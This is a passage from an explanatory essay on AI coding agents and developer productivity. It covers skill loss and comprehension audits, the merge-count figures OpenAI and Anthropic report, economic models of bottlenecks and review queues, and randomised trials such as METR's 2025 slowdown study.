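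Bainbridge also worried that people would lose skills they already have, and for programmers the evidence on this is mostly opinion. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). The company describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using its model Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that heavy use may erode.

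One employee worried more about losing the ability to use AI safely than about losing the ability to code alone. A senior engineer was fairly relaxed because they mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like. But they said they had learned this by coding "the hard way", and thought that earlier in their career they would have needed deliberate effort to keep improving while using AI. Bainbridge made the same point about plants that depend on the skills of their former manual operators. Some engineers now do the occasional task by hand to stay sharp.

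Other employees saw less of a problem. One admitted their skills were fading but thought they could get them back if they needed to. Another said talk of "getting rusty" is based on the assumption that coding will one day go back to how it was before AI. A third thought testing ideas faster had sped up their learning.

Anthropic interviewed the first 53 employees who responded, and they knew that the company, which sells Claude, could see who said what. Their comments are good evidence that some engineers notice the problem. To measure how much skill developers lose, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly as they delegate more.

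### Cognitive debt

A team can stop understanding its own project even if every member remains a good programmer. In 2026 the software engineering researcher Margaret-Anne Storey used the term "cognitive debt" for what builds up when a team produces software faster than its members can understand it. The name comes from technical debt, the extra work that developers create for later by taking shortcuts in the code. With cognitive debt, the code may be fine, but nobody can explain why it works the way it does or what a change might break.

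Cognitive debt is still a hypothesis, although the blog post *The machine can't be held accountable* claims that it "compounds exactly like technical debt". The loss of 6 percentage points that Martin-Lopez and colleagues found could be the start of such a debt, but they measured it within minutes of each task. They also cite an earlier experiment with 151 people, which found no consistent sign that code written with AI was harder for other developers to maintain. That result is reassuring about the code but provides little evidence about cognitive debt, because none of the developers maintaining the code had written it.

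A company could test the idea by randomly choosing which features developers build with agents and which they build by hand. After one, three and six months, it could ask the same developers to explain the code, fix a bug in it and add something new. People also forget code they wrote themselves, so the company would measure the debt as the difference in time and mistakes between the two sets of features.

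If the debt compounds, that difference should grow as delegated changes pile up. If the difference stays the same, a company can plan for it. Some developers should also have an agent during the later tests, because a gap in understanding that an agent can fill in five minutes is only a small debt.

### Auditing people's understanding

In *Whose Code Is It?*, Seo (2026) found that as AI contributed more, developers became less comfortable claiming ownership of code but remained just as willing to accept accountability for live systems. They could accept that accountability without understanding the code.

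In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose testing whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. They designed the audits for leading AI companies, where AI already writes most of the code and an unnoticed flaw could end up in the next model.

Independent auditors with access to the company's code and records would choose a piece of work, either at random or because people seem to have paid it little attention. They would prepare their questions before telling the team, then hold the meeting before anyone had time to cram. For perhaps ninety minutes, the team would explain how the work is designed, how the code behaves and can fail, and why they made their choices. The team could use AI to find and display things but not to produce answers.

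At least one person would have to be able to answer questions about each important aspect. For the date filter, an auditor might ask why it uses the payment date and what happens to an order paid for late on 31 March. Nobody would have to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, which often no one in the field can do.

The team would get a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company couldn't release anything that depends on the work until the team had closed the gap. Repeated fails would suspend that unit's right to release anything. Individuals would face no penalty, which should make them less tempted to bluff.

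Auditors would check only a sample. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits for the same chance. But finding one failure doesn't show how common failures are, since 17 audits would find at least one 58% of the time even at the 5% rate. A company would have to track the audit failure rate over a long period to know whether understanding was getting worse.

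Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried the idea in practice. There are few qualified auditors, and those who rely on a company for income or access may hesitate to fail it. The idea also rests on the assumption that people who can explain a piece of work will catch its faults. That is plausible but would need testing, for example by comparing later defects in work that passed the audit and work that failed.

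### How much understanding is enough

Supervisors may need less understanding than these proposals assume, and using AI doesn't have to reduce their understanding. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the seven people who asked only about concepts scored well and were still among the fastest. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning not cheating* that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool improved more, and with less effort, than those who practised alone. People who only saw an AI-written letter did just as well, so seeing a good example may have helped. Developers might learn from an agent's code in the same way if they read it, though cover letters are much easier to judge.

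Better agents would also leave fewer faults to catch. In the earlier example, with 60 changes a week and a reviewer who catches half the faults, about five faults a year would get through if the agent's fault rate fell from 2 in 100 to 1 in 300. If the reviewer became complacent and caught only a quarter, the fault rate would have to fall to 1 in 450 for the same result. Improvements of that size seem possible given how quickly agents have advanced. But if the easy faults disappear first, the remaining ones will be harder to spot, and reviewers will have had less practice at finding them.

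Automated tests can also replace some of the supervisor's understanding of the code. A test that checks whether the date filter includes the last day of the month will catch its omission every time, however tired the reviewer is. Someone still has to know that month-ends matter to finance, but that takes knowledge of the business more than of the code.

Some of Anthropic's engineers compared agents to earlier changes in programming. Most programmers no longer manage memory by hand, because modern languages do it for them, and few people miss it. The comparison is limited because a programming language has exact rules, so the same instruction reliably means the same thing, while an agent's code depends on how it interprets "date" in a request for a date filter. Developers can safely stop reading a layer of code once something else reliably checks that it does what they meant. Tests can do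 that for a date filter with fairly little effort, but checking is much harder for code where nobody has yet worked out everything that could go wrong.

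## What AI companies say about their own output

Some of the largest productivity figures come from the companies that make coding agents. OpenAI reported 500% more merged pull requests on some of its teams, and Anthropic reported eight times as much merged code per person. Both companies sell the agents they used, so they have a reason to publish their most flattering numbers. They also know their own code better than any outsider, and the increases are far too large to be noise. The counts are probably accurate, but they measure different things over different periods.

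### OpenAI's Symphony

In late 2025, a team at OpenAI set out to build an internal tool without writing any of the code by hand. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes how each engineer opened a few sessions of Codex, the company's coding agent, gave each one a task, and moved between them to check and correct the work. Most people could comfortably manage three to five sessions. Beyond that, they forgot which session was doing what, and productivity fell.

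The team's system, Symphony, lets engineers manage tickets (issues on a task board) instead of sessions. Suppose someone adds a ticket for the date filter. Symphony checks the board every 30 seconds by default. When it finds the ticket, it creates a separate workspace and starts an agent there. The agent receives the ticket's text and a file of instructions about how the team works. It writes the filter, runs the tests, opens a pull request and moves the ticket to a status such as "Human Review". If the agent crashes or stalls, Symphony restarts it.

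A person then checks the result, sometimes with a video of the feature working in the product. Before the change merges, the system resolves conflicts with other people's changes and reruns unreliable checks. An agent won't start on a ticket until the tickets blocking it are done. Agents can also add tickets when they find something else to improve, and people decide whether to schedule them.

Symphony removes much of the monitoring that Park and colleagues observed, but people still have to review the results. Engineers also lost the chance to correct an agent midway, and sometimes got back work that completely missed the point. They still use ordinary sessions for ambiguous problems and work that needs a lot of judgment.

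According to Kotliarskyi and colleagues, the number of pull requests that some teams merged rose by 500% in the first three weeks, to six times the old number. The Thai version of their post also gives the figure as six times.

The post doesn't give the old number or identify the teams counted as "some". Teams adopted Symphony voluntarily, so the early users may have had unusually large amounts of work that suited it. An earlier claim about Anthropic shows how far some teams can be from the average. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said AI was writing 90% of the code there, then clarified that this was true of many teams but not all. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide average closer to 50%.

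Three weeks is also a short period, and a team with a long backlog could merge dozens of small, overdue changes in that time and then run out of them. On the other hand, the comparison is probably with output that agents had already helped produce. The engineers who built Symphony were already using several agents each, and if the other teams were too, the sixfold rise came on top of any gain from those agents.

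Symphony may also change what a typical pull request contains. One ticket can produce several pull requests, and agents can create extra tickets that produce more. Engineers can start speculative tasks with little effort and keep only the promising results. Rejected results don't count as merged pull requests, but someone still has to look at them. Kotliarskyi and colleagues call pull requests "a means to an end". They give no figures for the size of the changes, the number of defects or the time people spent reviewing.

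### Anthropic's 67% and eightfold figures

The smaller of Anthropic's two best-known figures is a 67% rise in pull requests merged per engineer per day as its own engineers adopted its coding agent, Claude Code. The figure comes from *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, a January 2026 post that launched a feature for counting the work developers do with the agent. Anthropic calls pull requests an "incomplete measure" but a close proxy for what teams care about, such as shipping features and fixing bugs, though it offers no data to show that the proxy is close.

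Anthropic had already used the 67% figure before the post, in its December 2025 staff survey report, to describe what happened when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. The figure therefore excludes any gains from the much stronger models of 2026.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere the post gives the baseline as 2021–2025. The choice of baseline makes a fairly small difference, because output per person was flat until 2025, when it began to climb.

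Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains that Anthropic calculates this figure by dividing by the number of people who contributed code in the previous twelve months, whatever their job. If salespeople have started using agents to make occasional changes, they probably pull the average down. Kwa also reports that the figure was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and then 8 times.

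Anthropic warns that counting lines of code measures quantity over quality, and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The company also says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad the code.

Agents may still write longer code than people do. In an early-2025 METR trial cited by Kwa, ten developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for a middle value of 1.8 would reduce the eightfold rise to about 4.4 times the baseline. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the baseline. Even without any correction for length, eight times the code corresponds to a much smaller rise in a researcher's total output in Kwa's economic models.

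### Pull requests and lines of code

Pull requests and lines of code can change by different amounts, so these figures can't simply be put in order. Anthropic's increase did not necessarily go from 67% to eightfold within months, and OpenAI's sixfold increase does not necessarily fall between the two. The table illustrates this with invented weeks for a developer who used to merge six pull requests of 100 lines each a week.

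| What changes | Pull requests a week | Lines in each | Lines a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the old level) | 6 | 100 | 600 |
| 67% more pull requests of the same size | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 67% more pull requests, and much larger ones | 10 | 480 | 4,800 |
| Six times as many pull requests, each half the size | 36 | 50 | 1,800 |
| The old amount of code, split into smaller pieces | 36 | about 17 | 600 |

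In the third row, the developer merges 67% more pull requests and eight times as much code in the same week. In the last row, the developer matches OpenAI's sixfold increase in pull requests without writing any more code. Converting one measure into the other requires the average size of a pull request before and after the increase, which neither company gives.

More lines of code aren't always an improvement. The economist DeLong, in *Programmer "Productivity"*, sees no reason to doubt that Anthropic's programmers are writing much more code. But he recalls a story, probably apocryphal, in which IBM measured its share of a joint project in lines, while Microsoft was prouder of the code it had refactored. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, and it can make a program shorter.

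### Anthropic's newer counts

In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported a still larger increase, from about 2,500 merged changes a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. These totals cover the whole company, which tripled in size over the past year according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report. Hiring can explain only a small part of a twelvefold rise in four months.

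The choice of dates also helps explain the twelvefold figure. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes a chart that shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on September 9, so the figure seems to compare an average for May with that peak. The unit also changed. Between late May and mid-July, Anthropic replaced nearly all its pull requests with "change requests" in a new review system, and these may be larger or smaller than pull requests.

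*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that agents caused some of the increase. It followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so hiring faster coders can't explain all of the rise. According to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), commits per engineer reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level. The summary also reports a comparison of 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, in which the adopters added much more code after they switched.

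The same study found no difference between agents' code and people's code in how often someone later deleted or reverted it. This is better evidence about quality than any of the merge counts, though it misses flaws that nobody has noticed. The researchers also warn that engineers didn't adopt agents at random times. Someone might start using them just as a project needs a lot of new code, and would have written more that month anyway.

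Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so presumably much of it goes unread.

### Work that nobody would have done otherwise

In August 2025, the 132 engineers and researchers in Anthropic's staff survey estimated that Claude made them about 50% more productive on average. They put the gain a year earlier at 20%. Anthropic says the 50% roughly corroborates the 67% rise in pull requests. That is weak support, since the survey figure is an impression of productivity and the pull request figure is a count. Just over half of the respondents volunteered after seeing posts on internal channels, so keen users may be overrepresented.

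Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened without it. Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, extra tests and experiments that would have taken too long by hand.

Such work may be worth less than the average task. If a dashboard would take two days to build and nobody built it, it was probably worth less than two days of other work. It may be worth having if an agent can build it in twenty minutes, but counting it as two days of output would overstate the gain. Kwa describes similar "barely useful" code at METR, such as a tool that maps how a project's tasks depend on each other.

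But teams also put off valuable work because it is tedious or nobody has the skills. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The value of the fixes is hard to estimate, but users could notice a thousandfold drop in errors, which isn't true of a line count.

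The productivity gain depends on how much this extra work is worth, as a rough calculation shows. Respondents used Claude in 59% of their work, and 27% of that would not have been done otherwise, which is about 16% of everything they did. If output rose from 100 units to 150, around 24 of the 50 new units would be extra work. If that work is worth half as much as the rest, the gain falls from 50% to 38%, and if it is worthless, to 26%. If it is worth twice as much, the gain rises to 74%. This assumes that respondents counted every task equally when they estimated 50%, but they may well have discounted the extra work already.

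In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about their output, asking only about the kinds of projects they would have worked on without AI. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate these gains. Lines of code per person were 5.8 times the baseline that quarter, well above even the staff's own estimate.

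### Counts alongside other results

At Anthropic, an automated reviewer checks code changes for bugs before anyone accepts and merges them. The company ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot's website. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, but it doesn't report how long reviews take or how many defects per change get through.

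Some other software companies publish a second measure alongside merge counts. Salesforce reported that its developers merged 88.1% more pull requests each in July than a year earlier, and completed 90.5% more work items. If developers had only been splitting the same work into smaller pull requests, the number of completed work items should have stayed about the same, unless managers had also started splitting work items into smaller ones.

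Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* includes the number of incidents, meaning failures in the live system. Merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74, and incidents grew roughly in proportion. Each change was about as likely to cause a failure as before, but the company had more than twice as many failures to deal with. OpenAI's sixfold increase would mean something quite different if incidents had also risen sixfold.

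There is an outside estimate of what Anthropic's extra code achieved. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic had most of the key evidence redacted, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

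A doubling is far less than eight times the code, but the code could still be useful. Better models also depend on computing power and on choosing the right experiments, and more code can't replace either.

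## Why more pull requests can add little software: the economic theory

Even an accurate count of merged code can rise much faster than the amount of useful software. Theory suggests four reasons: some stages of the work don't speed up, changes wait in queues, the extra changes are worth less than the old ones, and people adapt their work to whatever the company counts. The worked examples below use invented numbers, except where they cite a source.

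### Stages that don't speed up

Suppose coding takes 30 of the 100 hours a team needs to deliver a feature, and an agent makes coding five times faster. Coding now takes 6 hours, but agreeing on what to build, reviewing it and releasing it still take 70. The total falls to 76 hours, so the work as a whole goes 1.32 times as fast. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

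Even if coding took no time at all, the team would work only 1.43 times as fast.

This formula is known as Amdahl's law, although the paper behind it contains no equations. Amdahl (1967) was writing about computers that split a calculation between many processors. About 40% of the instructions computers ran were housekeeping, which seemed to have to run in sequence. He expected this to limit the gain in throughput to five to seven times, even with improvements. He concluded that companies would waste their effort on parallel processing unless they sped up sequential processing by nearly as much.

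Amdahl's law gives the time needed for a fixed amount of work, but developers with agents also write more code. Economists describe this case with a production function, a formula that converts amounts of inputs into an amount of output. A common choice is the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

output = [a × code^r + (1 − a) × effort^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here "effort" is the human work of reviewing, coordinating and deciding, and a is the weight on code. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily code can replace that effort. All the quantities are multiples of their old levels, so they start at 1.

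Demirer and colleagues use this function for each step from lines of code to releases, and estimate from GitHub activity that σ is about 0.25. This makes r equal to −3, so with equal weights, six times the code with the same human effort produces only 1.26 times the output. The table shows how much this result depends on σ.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with six times the code | Output with unlimited code |
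|---|---|---|
| 0 (code and effort needed in fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.71 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.45 | No limit |
| 2 | 2.97 | No limit |

At 0.25, merely doubling the code already raises output to 1.21 times its old level, and all the code after that adds very little.

Economists call the inputs that hold back the rest "weak links". *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) explains that every task is essential when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. If a company had infinite amounts of everything except one task, that task would still limit its output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of desktop computers, which have 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s. People aren't 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. Conversable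 Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports Jones's illustrative estimate that replacing all cognitive labour with AI would raise GDP by 19%.

Software production has several such stages in a row. If the sixfold rise in code goes through two stages like the one in the example, it shrinks to 1.26 times after the first and 1.10 times after the second. Demirer and colleagues show that when inputs are hard to substitute, the first stage after the agent removes most of the gain. A modest improvement in a late stage, such as preparing releases, can therefore add more to final output than a huge improvement in writing code.

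The figure of 1.26 depends on the assumptions and isn't a forecast. If code had a weight of 80% instead of 50%, the ceiling would be 1.71. The example also holds human effort fixed, but a developer who spends less time coding can spend more on everything else. If coding went from taking half the day to taking none of it, effort on the rest could double, which would raise the ceiling from 1.26 to 2.52.

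### Waiting for review

Delays can grow well before a team reaches its limit. For example, a reviewer might be able to complete 10 reviews a day on average, working on one at a time. Changes arrive at random, and some take much longer to read than others. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time in days from submission to completion is 1 / (capacity − arrivals), where capacity and arrivals are both daily averages.

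| Changes arriving a day | Average time to completion | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

With five changes a day, the reviewer is idle half the time, which keeps waits short. If arrivals rise from five to nine a day, the average change takes five times as long to get through review. If agents raised arrivals sixfold, to 30 a day, the reviewer could still complete only 10 a day, and the backlog would grow by 20 every day.

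Real teams would act long before the backlog reached a thousand. Developers could submit less or the company could find more reviewers, but the quickest solution is for reviewers to skim. A reviewer who spends half as long on each change can complete 20 a day. If nine changes arrive a day, the average time to completion falls from a day to about 45 minutes of working time. The company's figures for speed and merged pull requests would look better, even though people were checking less.

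*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) compares buying agents without adding review capacity to installing more machines at the start of a factory line without expanding inspection. Review also takes up the code author's time. Bhati cites Google's finding that authors spend about an hour actively looking after an average change between sending it for review and submitting it.

A review queue limits how many pull requests a team merges, so it can't explain why a rise in merged pull requests would add little software. OpenAI's sixfold increase counts changes that had already passed review, whether because reviewers had spare time or because they checked less. But merged changes can wait again for testing or the next release.

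### Changes that are worth less

Suppose a team used to make ten changes a month, each worth 10 units to its users. With agents, it still makes those ten and adds fifty more that are worth 1 unit each. The number of changes is now six times as high, but their total value has risen only 1.5 times, from 100 to 150. A team that does its most valuable work first should expect something like this, because the extra changes are ones it had given lower priority.

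METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) works through the case of an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests. A document always takes an hour. A pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, so the engineer goes from 0.8 pull requests a day to four. There are at least three ways to describe the gain:

- With AI, the engineer could do the old day's work in 4.8 hours, which makes them 67% more productive.
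- Without AI, the new day's work would have taken 24 hours, which makes them 200% more productive.
- If documents and pull requests matter equally and each is less useful without the other, the value of a day's work rises by 124%.

The number of pull requests rises by 400%, more than any of these. The example also shows a problem with asking developers how long today's work would have taken without AI. Even accurate answers can overstate the gain, because without AI the developers would have chosen different work.

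*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) explains the difference with a demand curve, which shows how many tasks of a given kind a person chooses to do depending on how long each one takes. When the time needed for a pull request falls from five hours to one, the engineer adds some that are worth nearly five hours of other work and some that are barely worth one. Crediting every new pull request with four hours saved treats them all as worth five.

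The overstatement is largest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people hardly ever did before and now do in bulk because they take little effort. One of the two researchers began building personal apps once Claude could produce a working app from a single request. Like the dashboards at Anthropic that nobody would otherwise have built, each app was probably worth much less than the months of work it might have taken by hand.

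This argument depends on people choosing their tasks sensibly and knowing how much AI speeds up each one. METR notes that if they don't, its three measures could fall in a different order. The theory also doesn't determine how quickly value falls. If the fifty extra changes in the first example were worth 8 units each, total value would rise fivefold, almost as much as the number of changes.

### When the count becomes a target

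The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was writing about audits of British universities, in *‘Improving ratings’*.

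Pull request counts are easy to turn into a target. Suppose a team delivers a date filter, an export button and a bug fix in a month, each as one pull request, and its manager asks for six. The team could split each pull request in half, or it could add three more by asking an agent to reword some comments, update a library and write a test for code that nobody touches. Either way, the count doubles but users get the same filter, button and fix.

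This can happen without dishonesty. Small pull requests are easier to review, the extra test may be slightly useful, and a developer who picks three quick tasks over one slow one has broken no rule. Agents make padding easier because each extra change takes only a sentence to request, though somebody still has to review it. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* gives the example of a developer who makes ten pull requests in a day, nine of them minor documentation updates and one a critical infrastructure change. A target for the number of pull requests would give all ten equal credit.

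One response is to measure several things at once. In 2021, Nicole Forsgren, Margaret-Anne Storey and colleagues proposed the SPACE framework, which covers five areas: satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. Pull request counts measure only activity. Forsgren and her colleagues recommend choosing measures from at least three of the areas, including at least one measure that comes from asking developers. A company could count pull requests, check whether finance uses the filter, and ask reviewers whether they can keep up.

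DORA, a research programme at Google, focuses on how software reaches users. Three of its measures cover throughput: how often a team deploys software, how long a change takes to reach users, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed deployment. The other two cover instability, as the percentage of deployments that cause failures and the percentage that are unplanned work to fix bugs. IBM says the researchers added the last measure in 2024. Under that measure, an urgent repair to the date filter is rework, whereas in a pull request count it would be extra output.

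DORA has repeatedly found that fast teams also tend to be stable. But Bhati reports that in its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, greater use of AI went with higher throughput and lower stability. The survey can't show that AI caused either.

Teams can distort these measures too. If two of a team's 20 deployments fail, its failure rate is 10%. If the team splits the same work into 40 deployments and two still fail, the rate falls to 5%. Bhati proposes counting only "production-qualified changes", which have passed every check that their level of risk requires. That would exclude broken changes but still count harmless changes that nobody needs. Using several measures helps mainly because it is hard to distort all of them in the same direction.

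### What eight times the code could mean

Kwa concluded in a July 2026 note that coding agents probably more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, although these theories might suggest that the company's eightfold rise in code per person did little for its research.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up only coding. With an elasticity of one, a researcher's output is then multiplied by the square root of the increase in code, so 8 times as much code means 2.83 times as much output. Other elasticities give similar answers, as this selection from Kwa's results shows.

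| Elasticity (σ) | How many times faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's output, as a multiple of the old level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The answers are similar because Kwa starts from how much code researchers chose to write, which is evidence of how useful they find it. If other work is the bottleneck, researchers will move their time there, so they could write eight times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster, which frees a lot of time. If code can easily replace other work, they will spend more of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same increase. The two effects almost cancel out when they write about e² (7.4) times as much code.

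Kwa thinks researchers can't be spending as little as 3.5% of their time on code, and concludes that the elasticity at Anthropic is at least 0.5. Demirer and colleagues' estimate is 0.25, but they looked at the stages of making software on GitHub, while Kwa compares code with everything else a researcher does. Anthropic's researchers may also be writing more code than is useful. A reply to the LessWrong version of the note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, points out that the argument can run in either direction. Kwa trusts researchers to use their time well and infers that code can replace other work fairly easily, but someone who doubts that it can would infer that they are using their time badly.

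The most important assumption is that the new code is as good and as concise as the old code. If agents speed up important code much less than minor code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. If the new code is also 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, it falls further, to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa also assumes that researchers write code because it helps their research, though some may just enjoy working with agents. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

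Other people at METR disagree. Nate Rush accepts that output could have doubled but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure. Rush argues that if the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's simplest formula would then give a gain of about 1.6 times. Rush's figures are guesses as well, but they are plausible enough to make "more than doubled" uncertain.

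Anthropic could narrow this down with its own data. A commenter suggests having an AI delete every unnecessary line from large samples of human and AI code, then comparing how much each shrinks. Even a confirmed gain of 2.83 times wouldn't mean research as a whole moved that much faster, because research also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to estimate that such a gain would make overall progress about 1.77 times as fast.

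### What would loosen the limits

Once code is plentiful, improving the rest of the work raises output much more than producing more code does. In the CES example with an elasticity of 0.25, doubling the code from six to twelve times its original amount raises output by about 0.1%, while making human effort 30% more productive raises it by almost 30%.

Automated review is an obvious way to do that. In the queue example, 30 changes a day overwhelm a reviewer who can complete 10. If automated checks could safely clear 22 of the 30, the other eight would each get through review in half a day on average. Better agents would also help by producing changes that need less review. Demirer and colleagues treat a stage as fully automated once the AI's output needs no human review. The next stage that still depends on people then limits output.

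But Bhati asks what independent evidence there is that a change is right if one model writes it and another approves it. Having a person read every line isn't a good answer either, because it limits the team's output to what people can read. Bhati suggests matching the checks to the risk. A correction to the documentation might need very few, while a change to the payment system might need independent tests, a security scan, approval from the people responsible for that code, and a trial release to a small group of users. This works only if the team judges the risk correctly. For example, a change to a date filter may look harmless, but if finance uses that filter to close the accounts, a mistake could leave out a day's orders.

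Automated review also can't make a change more valuable. In the example with fifty minor changes, it would just get them to users sooner. A developer who replied to *Because 8 ≈ e²* said that coding was no longer their main bottleneck. They could test more product ideas than before, but weren't coming up with good ones any faster.

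## Randomised trials of developers' speed

Kwa and Rush disagree about Anthropic partly because nobody knows what its researchers would have produced without agents. A randomised trial can supply that kind of comparison between work with and without AI. Experimenters randomly choose which developers get an AI tool, or which tasks a developer does with one, and then compare the results.

Comparisons without random assignment can easily mislead, because developers may save AI for their hardest jobs, as they perhaps did at SAP. If a developer lists 20 jobs, including the date filter, and flips a coin for each one to decide whether to use AI, hard jobs are equally likely to be done with or without it. The two groups of jobs can still differ by luck, so researchers give an interval around their estimate, a range of effects that would fit the data reasonably well, which narrows as the number of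 jobs grows.

Random assignment doesn't make the tasks typical of a developer's work or show that they were worth doing. It also requires developers to accept whichever condition they are assigned, which many were unwilling to do by late 2025.

### Early trials of autocomplete

The early trials mostly tested autocomplete and are now dated. On tasks set by the researchers, AI cut the time needed by 21% to 56%. The higher figure, usually quoted as 55%, comes from GitHub's own researchers, who timed 95 developers building a simple web server. It is the most common productivity figure in the literature covered by *Vibe Coding* (2026), according to that review of research on coding with AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the task was unlike most software work and probably resembled much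 of the model's training data.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied developers' ordinary work instead. In 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave some of their developers access to GitHub Copilot before the others, in random order. Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot raised pull requests completed per week by 26%. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

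The interval is wide for such a large trial partly because many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. The researchers compared everyone who had an invitation with everyone who didn't, rather than users with non-users, because keen developers were more likely to sign up. They then scaled up the difference to allow for how few had used the tool. For example, if invitations raised average output by 10% and got 40% of people to use Copilot, the gain per user would be 25%.

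At Microsoft, the gain was clear for recent hires and junior staff but not for people who were more senior or had been there longer. Two of the six researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

Cui and colleagues used the number of pull requests as their main measure because the typical size of a pull request should stay fairly stable within a company. That assumption may have been reasonable for autocomplete, but AI could still lead developers to split their work differently. Becker and colleagues wanted a measure that couldn't be affected by how developers split their work.

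### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues work at METR, the same nonprofit as Kwa and Rush. Rush is one of the trial's two lead researchers. The researchers defined the tasks before deciding which ones would involve AI, then measured how long each task took. Splitting a task into three pull requests would therefore not change the result.

The researchers recruited 16 experienced developers who contributed to large open-source projects. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. Between February and June 2025, the developers listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task.

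When allowed to use AI, developers could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a chat assistant and an early synchronous agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' usual reviewers checked the work, and developers reported their total time, including any changes after review. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. METR paid them $150 an hour.

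Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. METR (2026) gives an interval of 2% to 39% for this result, so the true slowdown could have been very small. Hardly anyone had expected a slowdown. The table converts the estimates into minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
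| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers were fairly good at forecasting which tasks would take longest (a correlation of about 0.6), but they misjudged how AI affected their speed. Several weeks of using it barely changed their minds.

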